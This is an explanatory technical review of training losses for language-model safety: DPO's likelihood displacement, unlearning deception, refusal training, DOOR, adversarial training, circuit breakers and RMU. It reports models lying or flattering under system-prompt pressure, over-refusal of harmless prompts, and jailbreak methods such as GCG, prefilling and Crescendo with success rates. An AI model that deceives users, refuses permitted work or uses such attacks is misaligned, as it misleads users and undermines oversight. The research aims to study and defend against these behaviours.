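An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows what can go wrong. The first coordinate represents agreement and the second emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−1.5, 1). A developer wants the model to prefer "No" to "Never". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.5, −1), which points slightly towards agreement because "Never" is the stronger denial. Moving h by that amount changes the logits by −0.5 for "No", −1.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". This widens the margin between "No" and "Never", but if the probabilities were 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", then "No" drops to 0.75 and "Yes" rises to 0.24. When two responses are similar, subtracting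 one from the other removes much of their shared meaning, and the remainder may point in a direction the developer never considered. Training also changes the unembeddings, which pushes "No" back up, so the net result depends on which effect is larger.

Razin and colleagues observed this reversal in small experiments. They gave OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B statements to agree or disagree with in a single token, fine-tuned them briefly on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its worst, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the tokens that gained probability included "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

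These figures are the largest falls between any two points in training, so they overstate the lasting damage. In the OLMo runs, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 nearly all of the probability had moved to other spellings of "no". Without the initial fine-tuning, only Gemma-2B of the three models had tokens with a different meaning among those that gained the most probability. The experiments show that preference training can reverse a model's answer, but they don't show that the reversal usually lasts long.

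Responses of many tokens have a hidden embedding at every position. Write H₊ for the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and H₋ for the sum over the dispreferred one. From their theory, Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖²

The first term is the inner product of the two sums, and the second is the squared length of H₊. The score is higher when the model represents the two responses more similarly, and a higher score predicts more displacement. The full theorem gives every pair of positions its own coefficient, but the score sets them all to one. This is a rough approximation, since only about 69% of the coefficients were positive when the researchers checked.

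The score nonetheless predicted displacement well. The researchers ranked the examples in two general preference datasets by score, took groups of 512 from different points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. On one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the preferred responses' log probability fell more in groups with higher scores, in exactly the order the score predicted. In the groups with low scores, the preferred responses became more likely. Neither the number of edits separating the two responses nor a comparison of only their final hidden embeddings predicted displacement. The score tends to be high whenever the dispreferred response is the longer of the two, so the researchers normalised it for length before using it to select data.

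### Refusal training that weakened refusals

Displacement did its most visible harm in safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more often. For each of about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, they sampled two responses from the model and had a judge model label each as a refusal or non-refusal. They always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal and used another model to break ties. They then trained the models on the resulting preference pairs with DPO.

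On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The training didn't reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

The pairs caused the problem, because the models already refused so often that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO then lowered the probability of one refusal relative to a similar one, as with "No" and "Never", and some of the probability went to compliance. Training separately on pairs of two unsafe answers did similar damage. With human-labelled data that always paired a refusal with a non-refusal, the preferred refusals became more likely and the refusal rate did not drop.

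Two remedies prevented the drop in refusal rates while keeping the model's own responses. One adds a supervised likelihood term on the preferred response to DPO's loss. The other trains on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which is fewer than 20 prompts. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the added term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

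On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the log probability of the preferred refusals fell by 48 under plain DPO and rose by 29 with the supervised term. With filtering it still fell by 28, even though the model refused more often. Gemma-2B-IT showed the same pattern. Likelihood displacement therefore still occurred with filtering in these runs, but filtering probably made it benign by shifting the probability to other refusals. A developer who watches only the log probability of the preferred response could therefore reject a run that has made the model safer.

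### Removing deception from two reasoning models

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) compares losses that specify a replacement with losses that don't, using two much larger open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B. Both have 32 billion parameters and write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers targeted deception, which they define as a model asserting something it does not itself hold true. For example, a model might answer "Darwin" when asked which Australian town Japan bombed in February 1942, but agree with a user who suggests "Sydney" when the system prompt says to keep the user happy.

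The training data came from the models' own failures. Each model answered every question once in a neutral context and once under pressure, and a question was kept only if the model told the truth in the neutral context and gave in under pressure. Most of the pressure came from a system prompt that rewards agreement with the user. A small share came from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will lie, for example while playing a company spokesperson. This gave 1,359 cases for R1 and 2,760 for QwQ. Training with each method used a LoRA adapter and ran for 500 steps.

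The researchers tested R1 on 120 held-out questions and QwQ on 286, sampling three answers to each. A program flagged a question if any of the three visible answers asserted the false claim, and a language model then judged whether each flagged case was deception or an honest mistake. No human checked the language model's verdicts.

NPO, combined with a retain loss on honest answers in the neutral context, lowered the probability of the deceptive response under pressure. It cut judged deception from 66.6% to 2.5% on QwQ, but only from 50.4% to 25.0% on R1. Some of the probability removed on QwQ went to answers that were still flattering. Of 25 flagged answers that the judge examined, 20 kept the flattering tone and dropped only the false assertion, as in "your intuition is *so close* to the truth!" In a sample of 40 questions with one answer each, the number of truthful answers rose from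 11 to 31 on QwQ but fell from 18 to 11 on R1, so the probability removed on R1 did not go to the truth.

This version of NPO was a weak baseline. With a β of 0.1 for whole responses of about 500 tokens, the NPO term had nearly vanished by step 50, so the remaining 450 steps trained on essentially only the retain loss. Tang and Khanna therefore also tried a version that averages over tokens, with settings that keep the NPO term active for longer. With no target in the loss, one setting had very different effects on the two models. It reduced judged deception on QwQ to 0.3% and left most answers coherent, but on R1 it produced fluent text about correcting earlier corrections, and only 5% of questions got a correct answer under pressure. With a still stronger setting, about nine in ten samples from both models had no visible answer.

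Using DPO to train the models to prefer the honest response over the deceptive one reduced judged deception to 2.5% on R1 and 5.5% on QwQ. It also lowered R1's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, by 5.7 points and QwQ's accuracy on neutral questions by 6.7 points.

### What a named target costs

The most direct alternative is to use the ordinary likelihood loss to train the model to produce, under pressure, the honest response and reasoning it gave in the neutral context. Tang and Khanna call this counterfactual distillation. It needs no deceptive response and has no suppression loss. The share of responses judged deceptive fell to 2.5% on R1 and 0.7% on QwQ, and accuracy under pressure rose to about the same level as accuracy without pressure.

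However, the model had written those honest responses without seeing the system prompt. Training it to reproduce them taught it to ignore system prompts in general, a failure the researchers call context blindness. When asked to keep 30 harmless secrets, such as a surprise party, each model kept two. Before training, QwQ always followed an instruction not to use commas, but afterwards it followed the instruction only 20% of the time. Scores on MMLU and school mathematics hardly changed because those tests contain no system prompt to ignore.

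The proposed remedy, PACT (pressure-aware counterfactual training), keeps the same honest answers but precedes the reasoning with a short passage in which the model acknowledges the pressure and decides to answer on the merits. PACT also adds a retain set of harmless system-prompt tasks, including personas, formatting rules and secrets, with the original model's responses as targets.

| Training | Judged deception, R1 / QwQ | Secrets kept out of 30, R1 / QwQ | System-prompt rules followed, R1 / QwQ |
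|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% / 66.6% | 28 / 27 | 82.4% / 94.2% |
| NPO | 25.0% / 2.5% | 25 / 18 | 82.6% / 96.6% |
| DPO | 2.5% / 5.5% | not measured | not measured |
| Counterfactual distillation | 2.5% / 0.7% | 2 / 2 | 54.8% / 74.8% |
| PACT | 2.5% / 1.0% | 25 / 28 | 81.4% / 93.6% |

PACT needed both the acknowledgment and the retain set. Without the retain set, the models' reasoning mentioned the user again, but R1 kept only 6 secrets and QwQ 9. Without the acknowledgment, the models kept most secrets, but the reasoning mentioned the user in only 15% of R1's samples and 40% of QwQ's. This omission would matter to anyone who monitors a model's reasoning for signs of pressure.

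Each row of the table comes from a single training seed, so differences of a few points mean little. A second run of counterfactual distillation, for instance, left 5.8% deception on R1 instead of 2.5%. On R1, the gap between NPO and the methods with a target is much wider than that, but on QwQ the case against NPO is weaker than the paper's summary score suggests. NPO scores 0.45 out of 1 for forgetting there, largely because a string-matching program counted its answers as correct on only 22.4% of questions under pressure, whereas 31 of the 40 answers in the judged sample were truthful.

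PACT also has drawbacks. On questions that the models could not answer by themselves, their agreement with correct suggestions from the user fell from 81% to 25% for R1 and from 82% to 30% for QwQ. PACT's low deception rates come mostly from tests in which a system prompt demands flattery. Ten further training steps on deceptive examples brought most of the deception back. On a separate set of MASK questions, in which a persona had a reason to misstate facts, counterfactual distillation only about halved the rate of lying, from 34.5% to 17.5% for R1 and from 44.1% to 20.9% for QwQ.

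## How are these losses combined with safety fine-tuning?

A suppression loss leaves the model to find its own replacement for the unsafe answer. In safety training, researchers therefore usually add one loss that raises the probability of a safe answer to the same request and another that keeps behaviour on harmless requests as it was. The full objective is

L = a L_away + b L_toward + c L_retain

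where a, b and c are weights that the developer chooses. L_away is a suppression loss on the harmful answer, L_toward is typically the ordinary likelihood loss on a refusal, and L_retain covers harmless conversations. DPO handles away and toward in a single term.

### What the away and toward terms do together

In the earlier example with four possible openings, one gradient-ascent step against "Sure" lowered its logit by 0.40 and raised those of "Here", "Sorry" and the nonsense token by 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. One likelihood step on "Sorry" raises its logit by 0.90 and lowers those of "Sure", "Here" and the nonsense token by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05. Together, the two steps lower the logit of "Sure" by 1, raise that of "Sorry" by 1 and leave the other two unchanged.

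| Training | "Sure" | "Here" | "Sorry" | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| One step toward "Sorry" | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| One step toward "Sorry" plus one away from "Sure" | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Two steps toward "Sorry" | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The away step cancels the part of refusal training that would have made "Here", the other unsafe opening, less likely. For the first token of an answer, it is better to take a second step of refusal training instead of the away step. An away step is more useful for later tokens in the harmful answer, because ordinary refusal training may leave their probabilities unchanged.

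*Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) takes a different approach to the problem of unsafe alternatives. It builds the away term from the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another. When the distance between words is based on meaning, a shift from "Sure" to "Certainly" should reduce the loss only slightly. The method needs only a small set of unsafe responses, which the unsafe model can supply. The paper also examines over-alignment and the damage that contrastive data can do to a model's language.

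### Leaving out the safe answer or the harmless data

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried NPO because it had performed strongly in another study, but "after much tuning" they could not get it to work well on their benchmarks and dropped it. To build their training data, they took harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and wrapped them in jailbreak text, such as instructions to play a character who never refuses. They kept the cases in which a model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model.

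The paper gives no figures for those runs, so it is unclear whether NPO failed to stop the jailbreaks or damaged the models. The version tested also had no safe set. The result is therefore a reason for caution about using NPO without the other terms, and it doesn't contradict reports that NPO helps alongside refusal training. It does suggest that NPO's stability in unlearning benchmarks doesn't guarantee good results in safety training.

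The same experiments help show what an away term adds. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to answer a wrapped request with its own refusal of the plain one. For DPO, Irpan and colleagues used that refusal as the preferred response and the model's unsafe answer to the wrapped request as the dispreferred one. Both methods train toward the same refusal, and DPO also pushes the model away from the unsafe answer, although its multiplier also changes how strongly it trains on the refusal.

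The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded when the researchers applied them to the harmful requests in ClearHarm. It also shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak prompts that each model answered.

| Model | Attack success: before / BCT / DPO | Harmless prompts answered: before / BCT / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% / 2.1% / 2.2% | 95.2% / 92.2% / 88.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% / 3.5% / 1.8% | 93.3% / 90.5% / 88.5% |
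| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% / 33.7% / 20.8% | 98.1% / 92.4% / 91.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% / 11.0% / 5.6% | 97.1% / 89.4% / 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% / 2.9% / 3.5% | 98.1% / 73.1% / 63.8% |

DPO had the lower attack success on three of the five models, but all five answered fewer harmless prompts when trained with it. There were only 105 of these prompts, and the 95% intervals of the two methods overlap for every model. Neither method was consistently better on XSTest, another set of harmless requests that look dangerous. The refusal target alone gave most of the reduction in attack success.

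The right-hand column also indicates how far helpfulness can fall without a retain loss. Irpan and colleagues deliberately left out harmless training data to compare the methods in isolation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts after either method. They expect that mixing in suitable harmless examples would address this. Part of the drop in helpfulness came from how they chose among training runs, since some BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but also gave a smaller safety gain.

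### Away and toward losses in adversarial training

Researchers had combined the three terms by 2024. HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence), a form of adversarial training, which searches for attacks on the model during training and teaches it to withstand them. R2D2 searches for them using greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to find a string that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Sheshadri and colleagues credit HarmBench with pairing toward and away losses and with the away loss −log(1 − p), the unlikelihood loss.

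Their own method, latent adversarial training, also from 2024, attacks the model's internal activations. Let x be a harmful request, y_s a refusal, y_h a harmful answer, and δ a set of small vectors added to the activations while the model reads the request. The attacker chooses δ to minimise

−log p(y_h | x, δ) − log(1 − p(y_s | x, δ))

and the model then updates its weights to minimise

−log p(y_s | x, δ) − log(1 − p(y_h | x, δ)) + L_retain

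The attacker pushes the model toward the answer it is being trained to avoid and away from the answer it is being trained to give. A cap on the length of the perturbation δ keeps the attack from overwriting the request. In the Llama 2 experiments, the attacker could alter four of the model's layers, each with its own cap.

The away term in this formula applies to the probability of the whole answer. Taken literally, it would have almost no gradient for a long answer, which is the same reason unlikelihood has to be applied token by token. Sheshadri and colleagues write the loss as a sum over tokens in their unlearning experiments, and presumably do the same in their refusal training.

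The researchers tried two versions of the retain loss, both computed with no attack present. For Llama 2, they used the likelihood loss on answers in ordinary conversations from UltraChat. For Llama 3, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the next-token probabilities of the model in training differ from those of the reference model. The likelihood loss trains the model to imitate the UltraChat answers, whereas the KL loss only keeps it close to its own earlier predictions. The researchers suspect that this difference matters most when the model is better than the data, and they generally got better results with KL.

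The researchers compared refusal training with and without the adversary on Llama-3-8B-instruct, averaging results over three training runs. Adding the adversary, which perturbed the model's input embeddings as well as its activations, reduced attack success from 14.3% to 3.3% under PAIR, from 13.5% to 6.8% under prefilling and from 3.9% to 0.9% under GCG. The score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%, and training took nine times as much computation. On Llama 2, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. The researchers still found prompts by hand that broke the trained Llama 3 model.

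Both versions contained the away loss, so this comparison is little evidence of its effect. The gain came from the perturbations. A variant whose attacker only steered the model away from the refusal, and not toward the harmful answer, did about as well under some attacks and much worse under others.

Sheshadri and colleagues also combined the adversary with DPO to counter backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. The adversary's loss is the DPO loss with the preferred and dispreferred responses swapped. The retain term is also a DPO loss, computed on pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers.

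### DOOR, step by step

Zhao and colleagues tested refusal training with and without an NPO term. Their method, DOOR (dual-objective optimization for refusal), needs a harmful answer and a refusal for every harmful request. The requests came from the benchmarks SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. An aligned model readily generates the refusals. To get the harmful answers, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on 110 harmful examples, which was enough to remove its safety training, and then gave the copy the requests. They checked the pairs by hand.

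These harmful answers come from a lightly altered version of the model in training, so they are probably close to what it would write if a jailbreak succeeded. This is an advantage over harmful answers from an unrelated source, and it should also limit squeezing.

The toward term is refusal training with harmful openings, whose length the procedure draws at random for each example. After a request for bomb-making instructions and the words "Step 1: Gather", the target is still "Sorry, I can't provide that information". In symbols, the loss is

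−log p(y_s | x, opening of y_h)

The loss term that pushes the model away from harmful responses is negative preference optimization (NPO), applied to the complete harmful answer. Safe Unlearning, a 2024 method, had already paired a suppression loss with training on safe answers, but without the harmful openings.

The retain term is the likelihood loss on examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Zhao and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.8 and the other two terms together a weight of 0.2. They set NPO's β to 0.5 and trained for ten epochs.

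The DOOR paper argues from the gradients that DOOR improves on DPO in two ways. First, it trains the refusal with a separate loss, so the push toward refusing doesn't fade as it does in DPO. Second, its gradient has a component that lowers every response's logit in proportion to that response's probability, which should make it harder for probability taken from the unsafe response to end up on some third answer.

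That component comes from refusal training, however, and NPO works against it, just as the away step cancelled the fall of "Here" in the example above. If each response counts as a single token and the harmful openings are set aside, the strength of the component under DOOR is

(1 − r^β) / (1 + r^β)

where r is the harmful answer's probability relative to the reference model. It is zero at the first training step, when r is 1, and it approaches 1, its strength under refusal training alone, as the harmful answer becomes rare. The derivation in the paper omits a factor of two from NPO's gradient and therefore has the component start at one half. DOOR's protection for third answers is thus weakest early in training, and refusal training without NPO would have it at full strength throughout.

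### Weighting the tokens of a refusal

Some words in a refusal matter more than others. After a harmful opening, the decisive step is the turn to a word like "cannot" or "However", and the polite phrases around it could appear in many other answers. W-DOOR, the weighted version of the method, multiplies the likelihood loss on each refusal token by

w_t = (p* / p_ref)^(1/τ)

where p* is the token's probability under a model that already has strong safety training, p_ref is its probability under the reference model, and τ is a constant. Zhao and colleagues suggest a DPO-trained model as the source of p*, and they set τ to 5 in their main results. If "cannot" has probability 0.32 under the safer model and 0.01 under the reference, its weight is the fifth root of 32, which is 2. A token that the two models rate alike has weight 1. The weights are noisy, but in the examples with harmful openings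 they do pick out words such as "cannot".

W-DOOR also differs from DOOR in applying NPO token by token. In the earlier example of a 200-token answer whose tokens each fall from 0.5 to 0.45, with β at 0.5, NPO's multiplier for the whole answer drops to about 0.00005, so DOOR's away term, as written, would nearly vanish after a slight change. When NPO is applied per token, each token's multiplier is still 0.97. Zhao and colleagues attribute W-DOOR's advantage over DOOR to the weights, but applying NPO per token could account for some of it.

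### What refusal training and NPO each contributed

The table gives attack success in percent, first for Llama-3-8B and then for Gemma-2-2B. The training data for all the trained models, including the one trained with DPO, contained the harmful openings. The figures are the same in the March 2025 preprint and the version published at the ICML conference that year.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
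|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 / 34.6 | 30.7 / 19.0 | 19.8 / 9.8 | 52.1 / 55.4 |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 7.1 / 1.0 | 14.3 / 15.6 | 13.6 / 2.0 | 51.1 / 50.5 |
| DPO | 21.0 / 6.0 | 13.3 / 14.8 | 13.8 / 4.8 | 52.1 / 44.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 / 0.9 | 9.3 / 10.6 | 9.5 / 1.5 | 48.9 / 52.5 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 / 0.5 | 9.3 / 10.3 | 8.8 / 2.0 | 44.7 / 34.7 |

Refusal training accounted for nearly all of the drop in the success of prefilling attacks. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered attack success by 47.6 points, and adding NPO lowered it by another 1.6. This is expected wherever the training places a refusal after a harmful opening. Raising the probability of the refusal's first token there also lowers the probability of the harmful token that would have come next, because softmax probabilities sum to one.

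NPO added more against GCG and AutoDAN. On Llama-3-8B, it accounted for about a quarter of DOOR's total reduction under GCG and about 40% under AutoDAN. On Gemma-2-2B, it accounted for more than half under GCG but almost none under AutoDAN. The table has no error bars, so the smallest differences may be noise. Zhao and colleagues built the attacks against the original models and did not adapt them to each trained one, so the GCG and AutoDAN figures probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve by targeting the model in use.

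DPO was clearly worse than refusal training under prefilling, even though it used the same harmful openings, and its results there looked more like those of NPO alone. The log probabilities help explain why. After a harmful opening, where the model was supposed to refuse, the DPO-trained model gave the tokens of the safe answer a lower probability than the original model had, which is likelihood displacement. DPO and NPO also changed the output probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of an answer, while the methods with a separate refusal loss changed them more evenly at later positions.

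Neither DOOR nor W-DOOR reduced general ability much on Llama-3-8B. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, was 57.7% before training, 56.5% after DOOR and 57.3% after W-DOOR. On Gemma-2-2B, it fell from 53.6% to 50.4% after DOOR, 50.7% after W-DOOR and 47.8% after DPO. The refusal rate on XSTest stayed about level under DOOR but rose by roughly two to three points under W-DOOR. One possible cause is the random length of the openings. Many harmful answers start with harmless words, so a model trained to refuse after "Step 1" may also learn to stop partway through ordinary instructions.

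Longer training eased this problem. Most of the improvement against prefilling came in the first epoch, when general ability usually dipped. Later epochs restored general ability and often reduced unnecessary refusals. The researchers think the retain loss caused the recovery in general ability, but they inferred this from the training curves and didn't run DOOR without the retain loss.

### Conversations that turn harmful gradually

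The results in the multi-turn column are much less encouraging. They come from Crescendo, an attack that opens with innocent questions and gradually steers the conversation to a harmful one. DOOR left attack success close to 50% on both models. W-DOOR did better, particularly on Gemma-2-2B, but the attack still worked in 44.7% of cases on Llama-3-8B. As conversations grew longer, attack success fell with W-DOOR but tended to rise with the other methods. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training data, which contained no multi-turn conversations.

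A model trained with circuit breakers, a method that alters the internal representations behind harmful answers, did far better here. On Llama-3-8B, its attack success rate was 21.3% in multi-turn conversations, 4.5% under GCG and zero under AutoDAN, but 33.8% under prefilling. The researchers used a publicly released model trained by others, so differences in training data may explain part of the gap. The results still give a developer reason to doubt Zhao and colleagues' proposal that a low success rate under prefilling predicts resistance to other attacks. Their own methods rank in roughly the same order across attacks, but the circuit-breaker model does not follow this pattern.

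### Use by developers

Of these losses, DPO has the best-documented use in large-scale training. Zhao and colleagues cite Llama 3 as an example. This is evidence that one major developer used a loss that includes suppression, but it isn't evidence about the use of NPO or unlikelihood, and it doesn't show how much of Llama 3's safety training relied on DPO.

Convenience may matter as much as attack success in such choices. A full three-part objective needs harmful answers, refusals, harmless data and weights to balance the three parts. *SafeDPO* is meant to reduce this burden by building the safety constraint into a single preference objective, without the extra networks or multiple stages that many safety methods need. Irpan and colleagues would drop the harmful answers. They recommend consistency training partly because the model generates its own targets, so a developer who changes the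 rules on what to refuse does not have to rewrite an old dataset.

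## How do these losses relate to machine unlearning?

Machine unlearning has a precise definition of success, which safety training lacks. When a developer withdraws part of a model's training data, the model should behave as if it had been trained the same way on only the remaining data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues note in the NPO paper that retraining from scratch would meet this standard but usually takes too much compute, so researchers look for less demanding approximations, most of them based on gradient ascent.

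### What suppression leaves out

A suppression loss can push the probability of a response below what a model retrained without the data would give it. Suppose a withdrawn biography says that an author was born in Oslo, and the trained model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.95. A model retrained without the biography might give it 0.01. Gradient ascent and NPO have no term that stops the probability from falling below 0.01. If it falls to a billionth, the model has moved away from the retrained model again, and the unnaturally low probability is itself evidence that the model was trained on the biography.

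The standard also covers every prompt, while a suppression loss targets particular strings after particular prompts. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that such methods struggle when the answer uses tokens that were not in the unlearning data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested a model trained to unlearn a fictitious author's name. When the researchers gave the model the answer up to the name, it usually produced the name, with a leakage score of 0.9, so unlearning had mainly suppressed the sentence around the name.

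*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution about judging unlearning by a model's outputs alone. It separates the backbone, which computes the model's activations, from the decoder, which turns them into token probabilities. If the decoder ignores a piece of information, the outputs reveal almost nothing about it, no matter how much of it remains in the activations. Clean outputs therefore can't rule out that the information survives. The argument doesn't prove that it does survive gradient ascent, which normally changes both parts.

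Surveys of the field therefore separate suppression from forgetting. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression, which protects against people who can only send the model ordinary prompts. According to *SoK* (2025), gradient ascent trains the model to simulate ignorance when it encounters the data it was meant to forget. *SoK* also discusses whether suppression might be enough in practice. Suppression could be enough for a chatbot behind a company's interface, but the case is weaker for a model with public weights, which anyone can inspect and retrain.

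### From a copyrighted book to unsafe replies

In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) applied the same objective to harmful replies and to passages from the first Harry Potter book. They used three open models of up to seven billion parameters. Their away term is gradient ascent on the forget set, and their retain term is the KL divergence from the original model on normal prompts. An optional toward term trains the model to answer the forget prompts with random, unrelated replies. For the copyright test, they first fine-tuned the models on the book to make sure the training data included it.

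With gradient ascent and the retain term, the rate of harmful replies to unseen harmful prompts fell from 51.5% to 1% on Llama 2. The share of prompts that drew out text from the book fell from 81% to zero, even for passages outside the forget set. The models mostly produced whitespace, nonsense strings or one repeated character instead. A model that had never been trained on the book would continue a passage in ordinary prose, so this result is far from the retraining standard. Yao and colleagues say their goal is instead to make outputs as different as possible from the undesired ones, and they accept nonsense as a substitute when the training data contain no good answers.

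They argue for using gradient ascent in safety training mainly because of cost. Developers can collect harmful replies from user reports or by trying to provoke the model, whereas good replies often need human writers. Researchers later extended NPO in the same way, from unlearning invented biographies to suppressing unsafe answers. The formula stayed the same because the loss depends only on the probability of the undesired text.

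### Forgetting a fact and dropping a behaviour

The retraining standard makes little sense for most safety data. Yao and colleagues point out that the harmful examples need not come from the model's own training data. If they don't, there is nothing to remove, so the original model already meets the definition of successful unlearning. A model retrained without any harmful answers might still be unsafe, because it could assemble dangerous instructions from ordinary chemistry. Safety training is meant to teach the model a new behaviour, recognising and declining such requests, rather than return it to an earlier state.

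Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, also found a practical difference. In four open models of seven to eight billion parameters, a loss designed to remove hazardous knowledge reduced toxic text by only 2–3%, while a loss designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%. To build the second loss, they trained simple classifiers to find the direction in each layer's activations that best separates toxic from harmless text. The loss penalises any component along those directions in the activations for toxic inputs, at nine layers spread through the model. The directions differed considerably between layers, which may explain why a loss at a single layer had so little effect.

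### Losses on internal activations

The loss that failed on toxicity resembles RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). RMU's usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Let h(t) be the model's activation vector for token t at a chosen layer, and h₀(t) the same vector in the frozen original model. With E for an average over tokens, the loss is

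L = α E_harmful ‖h(t) − c u‖² + E_harmless ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

where u is a random direction of length one, fixed before training, c sets how far to push, and α weighs the two terms. On harmful text, the loss pulls the activations toward a meaningless point. On harmless text, it holds them where they were.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, replaced the random target. Their loss is

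L = a E_harmful max(0, cos(h, h₀)) + b E_harmless ‖h − h₀‖

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, equal to 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the original activation is (1, 0) and training has turned it to (0.8, 0.6), the first term is 0.8. Once the activation reaches (0, 1), the term is zero and stops pushing. RMU would continue until the activation had both the direction and the length of its random target, and Zou and colleagues found that the length needed a lot of tuning. During training, a falls from its starting value to half of it while b rises from zero to the same level.

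Neither loss contains a token probability, so neither sends a gradient to the layers after the chosen one. The harmful answer becomes improbable only because those later layers receive activations they cannot use. A model that refuses well never produces the activations that underlie a harmful answer, so Zou and colleagues often deleted the harmful request from the training text and kept only the answer.

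On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no change in general ability. Under prefilling, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The earlier test by Zhao and colleagues found a rate of 33.8% for a released circuit-breaker model, so the result evidently depends on the requests, the prefilled text and the judge. Zou and colleagues describe their method as removing the ability to produce harmful outputs, but attacks that manipulate the model's input vectors or activations still succeeded about 9% of the time, which suggests that some of that ability remained.

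### Training on 100 questions and testing on 100 others

The earlier DPO results on Mistral come from *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, a larger comparison of these methods that appeared at NeurIPS 2025. Zhang, Yang and colleagues split 200 harmful requests from HarmBench into 100 for training and 100 for testing. For each training request, GPT-4o wrote a refusal and an open model without safety training wrote a harmful answer. The training data also included the harmless dialogues, but no jailbreak prompts.

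The paper's own method, Safe Unlearning, uses the usual three-part objective. NPO pushes the model away from harmful responses, while likelihood losses train it on refusals and harmless dialogues. Without the refusal term, the models answered harmful requests with strings such as "useruseruser". Llama-3.1's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.78 to 3.23 when training omitted the harmless dialogues.

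The table gives results for Mistral-7B-Instruct first, then Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attack columns show the percentage of the 100 unseen requests on which the attack succeeded. The perplexity column gives each model's perplexity on harmful answers to those requests, written by the same open model that wrote the training answers. The over-refusal column shows the percentage of 250 XSTest questions that the model wrongly refused. The untreated models had further training on the harmless dialogues alone, which may have weakened their original safety training.

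| Training | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Perplexity | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogues only | 94 / 91 | 87 / 73 | 73 / 80 | 92 / 87 | 1.84 / 1.71 | 2.8 / 4.0 |
| Refusal training | 77 / 78 | 84 / 68 | 65 / 69 | 85 / 88 | 1.96 / 1.74 | 5.6 / 4.4 |
| DPO, large β | 19 / 42 | 28 / 34 | 41 / 48 | 0 / 12 | 39.9 / 2.2 | 17.6 / 8.8 |
| DPO, small β | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 25 / 14 | 0 / 0 | 16.7 million / 855,000 | 24.4 / 35.6 |
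| RMU | 18 / 11 | 23 / 8 | 52 / 9 | 3 / 0 | 4,580 / 33,700 | 2.0 / 11.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 8 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 19 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 21,500 / 1.76 million | 10.0 / 5.2 |
| Safe Unlearning | 4 / 1 | 5 / 4 | 26 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 763,000 / 589,000 | 7.2 / 29.6 |

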